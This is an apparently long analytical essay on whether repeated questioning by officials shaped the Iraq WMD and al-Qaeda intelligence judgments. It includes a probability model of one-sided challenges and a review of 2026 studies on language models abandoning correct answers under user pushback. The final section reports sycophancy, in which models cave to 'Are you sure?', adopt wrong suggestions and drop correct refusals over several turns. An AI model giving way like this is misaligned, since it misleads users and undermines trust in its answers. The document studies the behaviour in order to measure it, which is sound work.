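Newspapers reported that Cheney made about ten trips to CIA headquarters to talk to analysts, and critics often cite the trips as proof of pressure. The Senate committee found no evidence of such pressure. Wald notes that analysts were preparing papers on weapons at the time of the visits, but not the estimate itself. Some analysts told the Commission that senior officials kept questioning how strong the analysis was but did not press for changes.

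Before the analysts finished the estimate, Cheney had already said publicly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones, as Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* points out. The analysts therefore knew which answer he expected, and his visits could still have reminded them how much he cared. But he had reached his view without the estimate, so changing the estimate would have mattered to him mainly as a way to persuade others.

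Heavy questioning also produces more papers, as the Commission observed in discussing the president's daily briefing. When an official asks a follow-up question, the agency often sends its answer out in the same format as the briefing, so other officials receive it too. One official's intense interest in a subject can therefore generate many papers about it, and readers may take their number as a sign of the subject's importance. For example, if a vice president asks five questions about mobile laboratories, his colleagues may receive five more papers on the subject, all based on the same defector. Even if the analysts answered each question honestly, readers could think the evidence was growing.

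The ombudsman thought the Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the CIA's history, but he meant the amount of work, how long it went on and the seniority of the customers. He didn't think this pressure had changed their judgments. The Commission agreed and did not count a tight deadline as politicization. It told the president that the agencies needed pushing, "sometimes to the point of discomfort", and that nobody should accept an important assessment without sharp questions.

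Colin Powell's preparation for his February 2003 speech to the United Nations suggests that hard questions weren't the main problem. He spent late January trying to find every flaw in the intelligence he was about to present. A division of the CIA had been pointing out Curveball's flaws for months, but nobody told Powell. Some of the people who could have told him later said they had known about the doubts but not how much depended on Curveball, while others said they had known how much depended on Curveball but not about the doubts. Some people in WINPAC knew both.

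### Could pressure explain the weapons judgments but not the al-Qaeda ones?

Anyone who blames pressure for the weapons judgments has to answer Robert Jervis's objection that pressure did not change the judgments about al-Qaeda. The objection fits his wider criticism, in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), that neither the Senate committee nor the Commission used comparisons or tested other explanations.

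Foreign intelligence services also believed that Iraq had weapons, and Jervis writes that only a few scattered individuals doubted it. One was the French president, Jacques Chirac, who reportedly remarked that intelligence services "intoxicate each other". French analysts didn't answer to Cheney, so their agreement suggests that analysts could go wrong without pressure from him. But the Commission warned that Western services had shared a great deal of reporting, and even analysis, without always identifying the sources, so some of the agreement was not independent.

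Joshua Rovner argues that Jervis and the inquiries have too simple a picture of pressure. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) distinguishes direct politicization, in which leaders intervene to change a particular conclusion, from indirect politicization, in which they send tacit signals about the answer they want. An inquiry that looks for interventions will find only the direct kind. The idea of indirect politicization fits Pillar's view that analysts can learn officials' preferences from public arguments alone.

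In his FPRI essay, Rovner argues that the signals became strong in the summer of 2002, when the White House began to need public support for confronting Iraq. Officials asked about the same issues repeatedly, and some analysts suspected them of fishing for answers. He quotes former CIA official Vincent Cannistraro as saying that analysts who keep hearing "Keep looking!" begin to focus on what their political masters want.

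Rovner's best evidence is that, by his account, the agencies' internal documents continued to reflect how ambiguous the data were while the assessments they sent to policymakers became less cautious. Tenet later admitted this. The agencies also failed to reconsider their judgments in early 2003, after inspectors had returned to Iraq and reported no sign of a revived weapons programme. Rovner thinks the agencies had trapped themselves by publishing those judgments, because retracting them would have meant admitting error.

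The timing fits Rovner's theory less neatly. He dates the shift to mid-2002, but the CIA had dropped its caution about biological weapons by October 2001. He could move his date back, since officials were already interested in Iraq by then, but the analysts were also reacting to the September 11 attacks. The Commission thought that the attacks and the approach of war had led analysts to work from the worst case. Jervis adds that while the agencies were writing the estimate, a very well-placed source seemed to confirm that Iraq had weapons. The source's report was too sensitive to show to the analysts, but it reassured the officials in charge of the estimate.

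Rovner's framework also includes a rival explanation that he calls excessive harmony, in which officials and analysts believe the same thing and neither side challenges the other. Analysts who already thought Saddam had weapons did not need a signal from the White House to say so. Kerr's team of former intelligence officers had raised a similar possibility.

Jervis and Rovner can be reconciled if the same pressure has different effects depending on the evidence and assumptions analysts start with. On al-Qaeda, the analysts had reports that Saddam distrusted Islamic extremists, and they could check some of the claims. A columnist whom Wald quotes described CIA staff measuring ears and noses in photographs to show that the alleged meeting in Prague with Mohammed Atta had not happened. On weapons, they had few sources inside Iraq, no inspectors there since 1998 and a strong assumption that Saddam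 was hiding something. They had little evidence to contradict an official who expected the worst, and little wish to do so.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that analysts left to themselves would have put the chance of a working alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda at 15 percent and the chance that Iraq had banned weapons at 75 percent, and that the political climate added 15 points to each. The first estimate rises to 30 percent, and the analysts still write "probably not". The second rises to 90 percent, and they write "high confidence" instead of "probably". An investigator looking for reversed judgments would find none, and the al-Qaeda papers would seem to prove that the political climate had not affected the analysts.

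Jervis's comparison is therefore strong evidence against the claim that pressure was enough to produce any answer the administration wanted. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that pressure made analysts more confident in a wrong answer. But the numbers don't show that this happened, because the analysts might have reached 90 percent through their own assumptions, a fabricated source and fear of missing another attack. Separating these explanations would require knowing how confident the same analysts would have been under an administration with no wish to invade. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the shift between the earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence, which seems about right.

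The estimate also contained a judgment that the White House could not have wanted. In an article quoted in Duck of Minerva, Pillar points out that the agencies thought Saddam was unlikely to use such weapons against the United States, or give them to terrorists, unless the United States invaded. Pillar argues that the leaders were at fault, since the agencies' own paper undercut the argument for war. The judgment also counts against the idea that analysts simply wrote what officials wanted, at least about Saddam's intentions.

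### What the inquiries could not examine

In a statement published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the think tank she led, Jessica Mathews accused the Senate committee of "denying the obvious". She found it hard to explain the Pentagon's separate intelligence cell and officials' demands for raw intelligence except as pressure. She also objected that the committee had not examined how senior officials used intelligence, which left the agencies to take all the blame.

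The committee had split its work into two phases and left the question of whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence for the second. The White House also refused to let it see the president's daily briefings on Iraq's weapons. The committee acknowledged that without them it could not fully determine whether the agencies had properly conveyed their judgments to policymakers. The WMD Commission saw some of the briefings and thought they were more alarmist than the estimate.

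The Commission's mandate was narrower. The president's order did not authorize it to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence, so it could properly examine only the agencies' side of any pressure. Its members interviewed policymakers only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments, and they took no testimony under oath. Wald defends these limits as realistic, since no president would appoint a bipartisan commission to judge his own officials' honesty in an election year. She also thinks that trying to judge them would have destroyed the members' agreement about the agencies.

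The inquiries relied heavily on asking analysts whether pressure had changed their judgments. Wald, who accepts the Commission's finding, concedes that the denials may reflect the questions investigators asked, or analysts' reluctance to admit their real motives even to themselves. One reason to believe the analysts, though, is that almost none of them blamed the White House, even though by 2004 everyone knew they had been wrong and it would have been a convenient excuse.

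Honest analysts may also not know whether pressure shaped their judgments. Jervis cites research by political psychologists suggesting that people blend new information into their existing opinion as it arrives and don't remember how the opinion formed. An analyst who moved from "could have" to "has" over two years would have read hundreds of reports, heard Cheney's speeches and sat through many meetings. She could truthfully say that nobody had told her what to write, but she would be guessing if she said whether the reports, the speeches or the meetings had changed her mind.

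## How can repeated questions change a judgment when nobody gives an order?

A paper's judgment can shift toward a customer's view without anyone deciding that it should. The customer chooses which papers to send back, an analyst chooses which old reports to re-examine, and a manager chooses which draft is ready. Each may have a good reason. Documents and the testimony of former officials support some parts of this account. Experiments are relevant to one part, though their participants were not analysts, and the rest is conjecture.

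Much of the testimony comes from Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' work on the Near East and South Asia in 2002 and later became a public critic of the war. He has said that his former colleagues in the Counterterrorist Center faced the questions about al-Qaeda more acutely than he did, so part of what he describes may be second-hand.

### Customers send back the answers they dislike

A customer who likes a paper has little reason to reopen it. In a talk he gave after retiring, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, Pillar said that officials ought to challenge intelligence and that some challenges had brought the agencies closer to the truth. But he couldn't think of one official who had challenged an assessment while worrying equally about overstating and understating a threat. He compared the usual practice to a one-tailed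 statistical test, which looks for an effect in only one direction.

This is one experienced witness's recollection. A record of every request and the answer that prompted it would be much better evidence, but the 32 changes that Feith's staff requested concern only one paper.

Rovner uses domestic politics to explain why a customer would keep asking about a paper he could ignore. Leaders who have committed themselves to a controversial policy want the agencies to support it in public, because people presume that agencies with secret sources know things that others don't, and no other adviser can supply that support. Rovner compared cases from Vietnam, the Cold War and Iraq, and found that domestic politics explained politicization better than the organisations or individuals involved did.

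In Pillar's experience, open attempts to force a change in a judgment are rare and tend to make intelligence officers angry. A polite request to check once more gives them much less to resist.

### Another search can turn up a false lead

In an interview for the PBS documentary series *Frontline*, Paul Pillar described the pressure over al-Qaeda as a stream of morning questions and tasks. If analysts had found nothing the week before, officials asked them to look again. He thought this was bound to produce something, because intelligence files contain so many phone calls, meetings and journeys that someone who digs for long enough can link almost any two people. He told his interviewer that the two of them could probably be linked in the same way.

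The minister in the earlier example wants to hear that a neighbouring state is arming a militia. Suppose it isn't, and that each search of a new part of the files has a one-in-ten chance of finding a report that seems to describe an arms shipment but describes something else. The chance of finding at least one such false lead is 41 percent after five searches and 65 percent after ten. An analyst who finds one on the tenth search has done nothing dishonest. But if she sends it to the minister without mentioning the nine searches that found nothing, he will think it means more than it does.

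Analysts did search for links repeatedly, according to Kerr and colleagues, who reviewed the Iraq work for the CIA. The team also found that reports from American agents too often described the same source in different ways. Analysts therefore thought they had more independent confirmation than they did, which would make a false lead look stronger. But neither Kerr's team nor Pillar traces a particular false report to a repeated search, so the connection between the two remains conjecture.

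Many of the links that analysts found were also real. Pillar accepts that Iraqis and al-Qaeda members met in the early 1990s, and says they were mainly assessing each other. He thinks the mistake was to treat a list of contacts as a relationship without asking whether they showed cooperation, rivalry or suspicion.

### Work on one question crowds out others

Every search also takes time that analysts could have spent on something else. Pillar says the work on Iraq and al-Qaeda was research in support of one line of argument, rather than an inquiry into who supported al-Qaeda or how Iraq might threaten the United States. He calls that politicization even if every analyst involved kept her integrity. This kind of politicization doesn't fit the narrow definition, and it fits the ombudsman's poorly, because it could happen without anyone handling a report unprofessionally.

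The choice of question can still mislead an analyst. If she is asked who supports al-Qaeda, she will compare several states and private donors. If her customers ask five times about Iraq, she will collect much more material on Iraq than on the others, and the case against Iraq may look strongest for that reason.

Kerr's team found documentary evidence that the search for information on Iraq's weapons was narrow. Around the time of the October 2002 estimate, the CIA's weapons center published a detailed list of the information it needed about Iraq's weapons programmes. The center assumed that the programmes existed, and nobody treated the gaps in what analysts knew as a reason to doubt it. Meanwhile, the agencies collected surprisingly little on how two decades of war and sanctions had affected Iraq.

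However, Kerr's team blamed the narrow search mainly on the agencies' own assumptions and on years of cuts after the Cold War. The documents therefore don't show that customers' questions narrowed it.

A subject can also get too little attention because customers don't ask about it. By Pillar's account, the administration did not ask the agencies what would happen in Iraq after an invasion. The agencies assessed it on their own initiative and predicted a long and turbulent transition. The only response he received from anyone senior was that the assessment was too pessimistic. Kerr's team later judged that the work on post-Saddam Iraq was largely accurate but had little or no effect on policy.

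### Analysts prepare for the next question

An analyst who has answered the same question four times will expect it again when she writes her next paper. She may add a source or explain a weak step, which improves the paper, but she may also soften a sentence that she knows would prompt the question again.

The evidence that analysts think this way is testimony, some of it informal. At Pillar's talk, Gary Sick of Columbia University described a recent retreat where senior CIA analysts kept asking him how to tell the boss that what he wants to think isn't true. Pillar replied that even the gloomiest assessment should identify ways to improve the situation, and that officials are entitled to ask for this. His advice is sensible, but an analyst who follows it has already begun to consider how her paper will make the customer feel.

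She also has a reason to keep him interested. Pillar told Frontline that being irrelevant is one of the worst things for an intelligence officer, and that being challenged is better than being ignored.

Managers can anticipate trouble too. The WMD Commission noted that drafts which fitted current policy passed through review more easily, but Pillar complains that it didn't ask the managers why. He thinks the obvious answer is that they wanted to avoid putting unwelcome papers on officials' desks, though this is an inference. He also suggests that analysts who expected an invasion may have leaned toward warning because they did not want chemical weapons to surprise American troops. Either motive would produce much the same paper. An experimenter could separate the two by giving two groups of analysts the same file and telling only one group what the minister hopes to read.

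### The wording changes and the judgment stays

The best documentary evidence concerns changes that left the main judgment intact. The CIA made half the changes Feith's staff wanted but kept its conclusion on al-Qaeda, and the public paper on Iraq's weapons omitted fifteen of the classified estimate's forty caveats. Pillar imagines dozens of analysts each making a sentence slightly less qualified, perhaps without noticing. He suspects that without politicization the weapons judgments would have been fundamentally the same, but with different emphasis and caveats.

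A caveat can also disappear without anyone editing the text. Kerr's team thought that daily briefings and other personal contact with the most senior officials probably made conclusions sound more certain than the facts allowed, because briefers don't recite the caveats that go with a written paper. An official who keeps asking questions will hear more of these spoken answers.

These records show what changed but seldom why. Kerr's team doubted that receptive policymakers had caused the errors about weapons, and thought that they had mostly deferred to experts with secret information. The team judged that even without strong interest from policymakers, a review of analysts' long and firmly held assumptions would probably not have changed their minds.

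### What a repeated question tells the analyst

An analyst who is asked again should become less confident only if the customer is more likely to ask when she is wrong. A minister who dislikes the answer "probably not" will send it back whether or not the neighbour is arming the militia, so his request is not evidence either way. If she was 80 percent sure before he asked, she should remain so.

The minister's request does carry evidence if he knows something, perhaps because a foreign counterpart has told him about a convoy. Suppose this leads him to query 60 percent of the analyst's wrong papers and 30 percent of her right ones. If 80 of her 100 papers are right, he will query 24 right papers and 12 wrong ones. Two-thirds of the papers he queries are right, so when he queries one, she should lower her confidence in it from 80 percent to 67.

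She should lower her confidence only once for the same hunch, because repeating the request adds no evidence. If she treated each request as new evidence, her confidence would fall to 50 percent after the second and 33 percent after the third, and she would conclude that she was probably wrong because of one man's hunch. The hunch may not be his own, since he could have picked it up from a paper her agency wrote. He would help her far more by telling her about the convoy, which she could check.

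A second look can also help when the customer's request gives analysts no new information, if the first review was careless, because the files may contain evidence they missed. The October 2002 estimate was a good candidate for a second look. According to Kerr's team, three people drafted separate sections of it against a tight deadline, which made it almost impossible to apply the same standards of evidence throughout. But officials already agreed with its main judgments, and none seems to have sent it back.

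### A model of one-sided questioning

A simple model shows how much one-sided questioning could matter. It assumes that each question has two possible answers and that the customer prefers one of them. He accepts that answer whenever he gets it. If he gets the other one, he challenges it up to n times and stops as soon as it changes. The model uses four chances:

- a is the chance that the analyst's first answer is right.
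- c is the chance that one challenge dislodges a right answer.
- k is the chance that one challenge corrects a wrong answer.
- r is the chance that the customer's preferred answer is right.

The chance that the final answer is right is then

r[a + (1 − a)(1 − (1 − k)^n)] + (1 − r)a(1 − c)^n

The first term covers cases in which the customer's preference is right. He accepts the analyst's right answers, and his challenges correct some of her wrong ones. The second term covers cases in which his preference is wrong. He then accepts her wrong answers because they match his preference, and challenges her right ones.

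Suppose an analyst answers 100 questions, with a = 0.8, c = k = 0.1, n = 5 and r = 0.5. Setting c equal to k means the challenges contain nothing that would help her tell a right answer from a wrong one. The customer's preference is right on 50 questions. She first gets 40 of these right and 10 wrong, and five rounds of challenges correct about 4 of the wrong answers. She also gets 40 of the other 50 right, but there the customer challenges the right answers, and she drops about 16 of them. She ends with about 68 right answers instead of 80.

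The challenges also tilt the errors toward the customer's view. Before them, 10 errors favoured his view and 10 went against it. Afterwards, about 26 favour it and 6 go against it. About 70 of the 100 papers now agree with him, up from 50, and only 63 percent of those 70 are right.

The table shows the share of right answers for other values of r and n, with a kept at 0.8 and both c and k at 0.1.

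| Chance the customer's preference is right (r) | No challenges | 1 challenge | 5 challenges | 20 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

When c equals k, questioning helps only if r is greater than a, meaning that the customer's preference is right more often than the analyst is. Such a customer has little need of an analyst. With enough challenges, every answer ends up matching his preference, so accuracy approaches r regardless of what the analyst knows.

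The results are better if challenges correct wrong answers more easily than they overturn right ones. If k is 0.3 and c is 0.02, five challenges raise accuracy from 0.80 to about 0.84 even when r is 0.5. An analyst who goes back to the evidence each time, and changes her answer only when she finds a reason, might achieve something like this. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, derives a related rule for language models that receive a single empty challenge whatever their answer. Applying that rule also requires measuring both rates. In the notation used here, the challenge helps only if a is below k/(k + c), so for a model that is right 80 percent of the time, k would have to be more than four times c.

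In the model's example, about 30 unwelcome answers withstand all five challenges, and 80 percent of them are right, the same share as before the first challenge. Survival is a sign of accuracy only when wrong answers are more likely than right ones to change when challenged. The CIA's judgment on al-Qaeda survived a great deal of questioning, but the better reason to trust it is that analysts could check some of the claims made against it.

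The model assumes that the analyst is equally accurate whichever answer the customer prefers, and it ignores changes in confidence. Its most doubtful assumption is that rounds are independent, so that an analyst who has held firm four times is as likely to give way on the fifth request as on the first. If instead 10 percent of analysts give way at once and the rest never do, accuracy falls to 0.77 after the first challenge and stays there. If analysts tire, and the chance of a change rises by five points a round, from 10 percent to 30 percent, accuracy falls to about 0.60 after five rounds. Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth for analysts, so the 0.68 is an illustration of the process, not an estimate of the damage in 2002.

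The same arithmetic applies to smaller parts of a paper. If an analyst has a 2 percent chance of reversing her main judgment at each request, the judgment has a 90 percent chance of surviving five requests. A caveat that she has a 10 percent chance of dropping each time has a 59 percent chance of surviving all five. A paper with ten such caveats would probably lose about four of them and keep its conclusion, which resembles the pattern in the Iraq documents.

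### Experiments on criticised answers

Psychologists have measured how often people change their answers after criticism, using a test designed for police interviews and other forensic work. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (Hein, Scheuble and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Participants hear or read a short story about a woman who is robbed of her handbag on holiday in Spain, then write down or repeat what they remember. They answer 20 questions, 15 of which suggest something false. Regardless of their answers, the examiner tells them that they have made a number of errors and must answer the questions again, more accurately. The number of answers they change is called Shift.

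Hein and colleagues tested 560 German students online and found an average Shift of 1.8 out of 20, or 9 percent of answers. The original British sample, 157 members of the public tested in person, averaged 2.9, or about 15 percent. The other samples they list averaged between 2.6 and 5.3. The highest average came from a Japanese sample that was also tested online, though with a different story, so a written challenge doesn't always have less effect than one from a person in the room.

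Shift counts changes in any direction, so it can't be used as either c or k. On one question, 26 percent of the German students changed their answers, but the share who accepted its false suggestion rose only from 48 to 52 percent. Overall, the criticism made people slightly less accurate on the questions that suggested something false. Between the first and second rounds, the average number of false suggestions accepted rose from 1.4 to 2.0 among the students and from 4.6 to 5.6 in the British sample.

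Confidence seems to play a part. In Szpitalak and Polczyk's *Reducing interrogative suggestibility* (2020), people wrote about their greatest achievements and then received made-up praise for either their memory or their independent judgment. Both kinds of praise reduced Shift. People whose managers back them may therefore find it easier to keep an answer, though the experiment involved neither analysts nor managers.

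The experiments show that criticism without new information can change some people's answers within minutes, but the rates they measured don't apply to intelligence work. The participants relied on their memory of a story and could not look anything up, while an analyst can reopen the file. The examiner told them they had made mistakes, which is stronger pressure than asking them to look again. On the other hand, he had no power over their careers and no policy to defend. An analyst also has to justify a new answer to colleagues, who may hold her to the old one or may be tired of the argument themselves.

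The test has two further gaps. Every participant received the criticism, so its effect can't be separated from that of hearing the questions twice. The test also stops after the second round, so it can't show whether people who held firm the first time would give way on the fifth, which is the most important question for the model.

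## Do language models give up correct answers when users push back?

Language models often give up correct answers after pushback. How often depends on the model, what the user says, and how much the model can write before it answers again. In tests from 2026, one model gave up under 4 percent of its correct answers after an empty challenge, and another gave up about 60 percent. When the user named a wrong answer, some models adopted it almost every time. Several models also corrected mistakes after a challenge, and a few ended up more accurate than before.

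### The standard experiment

A researcher asks a model a question with a known answer, such as which planet is the largest, then objects to the reply, whether or not it was right, and scores the model's next answer. The cave rate is the share of right answers that the model drops, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Many researchers report only the cave rate, so a model that drops a fifth of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones gets the same score as one that drops a fifth and corrects none.

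The objection is usually an empty challenge, a named alternative or a repeated challenge. A named alternative, such as "I think the answer is B", usually comes without a reason. A repeated challenge lasts several turns, sometimes in the same words and sometimes with something new each time. This is the closest match to the minister who keeps sending a paper back, but researchers have mostly tested single objections. Even *Who Flips?* (2026), which used more than 500,000 model calls, challenged each answer only once and did not test whether a good argument could correct a wrong answer.

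In 2023, researchers began testing how models respond to challenges that contain no new evidence or argument. In their FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Sharma and colleagues found the same behavior in several commercial assistants. In these early studies, chat models gave up correct answers on 10 to 80 percent of questions, depending on the model and the wording. Most of those models are now out of date, so the newer results below matter more.

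### Empty challenges and named alternatives

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of objection on the same multiple-choice questions. They tested 13 versions of open models, which anyone can download and run. Each had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and a rough measure of a model's size. Before objecting, the researchers measured how strongly each model preferred the right option to a wrong one. They then sorted the questions into five groups by the strength of that preference.

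After an empty challenge, the released chat models dropped more than half of the correct answers they were least certain of, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B dropped nearly all of them. The models dropped fewer of the answers they were most certain of, but still between 6 and 52 percent. When the user instead named a wrong option, the chat models switched to it on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. For most of them, greater certainty then made little difference. OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave up all of its most certain answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, giving up only about a quarter.

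The same wrong suggestion misled the chat models less often when the user put it in the original question than when the user raised it after they had answered. In the original question, they followed it 12 to 52 percent of the time. Having already given an answer therefore did not make these models harder to sway, though a person who had just given a firm answer might be expected to defend it.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower rates but the same ordering. A neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers, and explicit false claims changed 15 to 34 percent. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, still switched from a right judgment to a wrong one in 18 percent of trials.

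Pushback that names an answer can also help, if the user is right. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, of which it got 119 right. When the user's next message stated a wrong answer, the model gave up 77 of its 119 correct answers. When the message stated the correct answer, the model adopted it on 57 of the 81 questions it had got wrong. In other tests by Tran, Qwen and Llama models usually copied the user's words exactly. Pushback of this kind makes a model about as accurate as its user. The accuracy model for analysts gives the same result after many challenges.

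A model that resists one kind of objection may still give way to another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models with nine different objections. They compared each conversation with an otherwise identical control without the objection, because models sometimes change their answers unprompted. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without stating an opinion. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the dispute. Across ten of the models, the ranking by susceptibility to opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking by susceptibility to disputes. An organisation that chose a model because it held firm against "Are you sure?" would therefore know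 little about how it responds to "I think it's the other one".

These rates can also depend on the exact wording of the pushback. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, tested eight open models with four types of pushback, each worded five ways: a plain objection, an appeal to an expert or source, an expression of distress, and an appeal to what other people think. Qwen models were more likely to give in to a plain objection than to distress, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did the opposite. Their earlier work, which used one sentence per type, had found the same preference in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but that result disappeared when they varied the wording. Running the same model with less precise arithmetic also changed about one result in ten. Differences of a few points between studies therefore mean very little.

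### Do empty challenges repair wrong answers?

Tran concludes that an empty challenge leads models to abandon correct answers without fixing wrong ones. Lee finds that models with room to reason correct themselves more often than they give up correct answers. The table compares their results, with the accuracy change in percentage points. Tran's figures come from the counts for 200 questions.

| Study and model | Questions | Room to reply | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
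|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran, Qwen2.5-7B | Open trivia | A short phrase | 60% | 15% | −29.5 |
| Lee, Qwen3-4B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Lee, Qwen3-4B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Lee, Qwen3-8B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Lee, OLMo-2-7B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
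| Lee, Qwen3-4B | Multiple choice (ARC) | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time, so 96 tokens is a few sentences and 1,024 is more than a page. MMLU is a large set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

The two studies mostly agree on corrections once reply length is taken into account. Qwen3-4B corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers when limited to 96 tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 15 percent in Tran's short-answer format. Lee's high correction rates appear only when the model has room to write out its working. Tran's results on grade-school arithmetic are consistent with this. Written working should help there, but with short answers, asking the model to answer again corrected only 14 of 188 mistakes. Tran notes that the experiments did not test step-by-step reconsideration.

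The kind of question also matters. Reasoning may lead a model to the right answer in physics, but it can't supply a painter's name that the model never learned. Multiple choice also makes lucky corrections easier. Switching at random to one of the other three options could correct at most a third of wrong answers, so Lee's 43 percent correction rate is too high to be luck alone.

But Lee's design probably makes the challenge look more useful than it was. The model gave its first answer as a single letter and could reason in writing only after the challenge. Lee did not include a comparison in which the model could reason without an objection, so some of the gain may come from the chance to reason. A drafting assistant that has already reasoned its way to a first draft could gain much less from "Are you sure?".

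The difference in cave rates is harder to explain, because reply length had little effect on them in Lee's tests. Qwen3-4B caved on 8 percent of right answers with short replies, against 60 percent for Qwen2.5-7B in Tran's test. Scoring explains part of the difference. Tran's main scorer looks for the right answer in the reply, so if a model withdrew its answer without giving another, the scorer would mark the reply wrong. Lee always took the letter the model gave the highest probability, so the model could not withdraw its answer without switching to another.

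Aamir and Bin Adil tested the same model as Tran on questions from the same trivia collection. They counted only replies that committed to a wrong answer, allowed replies of up to 150 tokens and averaged over 20 objections. Their results imply that the model gave up correct answers about 18 percent of the time. Tran's figure of 60 percent holds for one objection and one way of scoring, but it looks like the high end for that model.

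Larger models also seem to handle pushback better. In Aamir and Bin Adil's earlier *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters gave up about 42 percent of their right answers and corrected about 13 percent of their wrong ones. In the later study, the smallest Qwen model gave up right answers at 5 times the rate it corrected wrong ones. The two rates were about equal at 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the ratio fell to 0.7 in the largest Qwen model, which has 14 billion. Aamir and Bin Adil had predicted that pushback would do more harm than good at every size, and they report that they were wrong.

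If a challenge makes a model abandon right answers at the same rate as it corrects wrong ones, then by the break-even rule in Lee's paper it helps only when the model is right less than half the time. Qwen2.5-7B got 345 of the 568 trivia questions right, so at equal rates it would lose more right answers than it gained. The same rule favours the challenge in Lee's main test, where Qwen3-4B was right 66 percent of the time and the challenge would have hurt only if the model had been right more than 76 percent of the time.

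The opening of a model's reply is a poor guide to whether it changed its answer. When Lee challenged OLMo-2's correct answers and allowed long replies, the model opened with a concession such as "You're right" but kept its answer 80 percent of the time.

### Pushback over several turns

Asking again in the same words rarely fixes a mistake. Tran took the 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked once to answer again. By the tenth turn, further requests had corrected 3 of them, and a fresh conversation corrected none. In the accuracy model for analysts, each challenge has the same chance of correcting a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, at least, the first request had already corrected the mistakes that a single request could fix.

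Models give up right answers more often under repeated pressure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on medical questions. A model first chose between the right answer and one wrong one, and in each later turn the user suggested another wrong answer. Although the user never argued or complained, 14 of the 17 models did worse on US medical licensing questions than when they saw every option at once. The average drop across all the models was 16 points.

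The drop was twice as large when the right response was to decline every option. Guo and colleagues removed the correct answer, so that "none of the above" became correct, and then suggested wrong answers one by one. On the licensing questions, the rate at which models declined every option was 32 points lower than when they were asked only once. On a set of published clinical cases, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell 2 points when it had to defend a right answer, but its abstention rate fell 30 points when it had to defend a refusal.

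This result is worrying for intelligence work, where "the reports don't support that" is often the correct answer. The CIA's analysts gave Feith's staff that answer about a close relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The same study also compared how models that had rightly declined to answer responded when offered a right or a wrong answer. Some models accepted both at nearly the same rate, up to 50 percent of the time, so their acceptance was almost no evidence that the suggested answer was right.

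In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) used more realistic conversations and newer models. Another language model played a user with a personality and a goal, who pressed for a particular answer over five messages and reacted to the replies. In one example, the user wants help manipulating test data before a performance review. A separate model read each conversation and judged whether the assistant had given way. It agreed with human judges about as well as the human judges agreed with each other. Of the 500 conversations, 390 tested sycophancy.

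With an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), all eight models gave way often. Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's xAI, failed in 26 percent of the conversations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 27 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a failure rate between Grok's and Gemini's. The most common failure was abandoning a supported position under pressure alone. Of all the failures, 94 percent came after the first reply.

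The rates are useful for comparing models but are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues built each scenario twice and, where they could, kept the version that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models in the final test, had failed.

When they repeated the test with an instruction to put accuracy first, every model improved. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27 to 3 percent and Gemini's from 64 to 7 percent. But replies also became colder, which matters less in an intelligence paper than in a chat about a family quarrel. They more often ignored or misdescribed what the user had said about his own situation. On the 110 conversations designed to test this, GPT-6 Astra's failures rose from 1 to 16 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 2 to 13 percent.

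With the accuracy instruction, no model in 16 runs refused to change its position when the user gave a good reason, though those scenarios may have been easy. A similar instruction had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B in Lee's test, so prompts seem to work better on some models than on others.

### Where the behaviour comes from

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good replies. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and developers train the model to produce replies more like the preferred ones.

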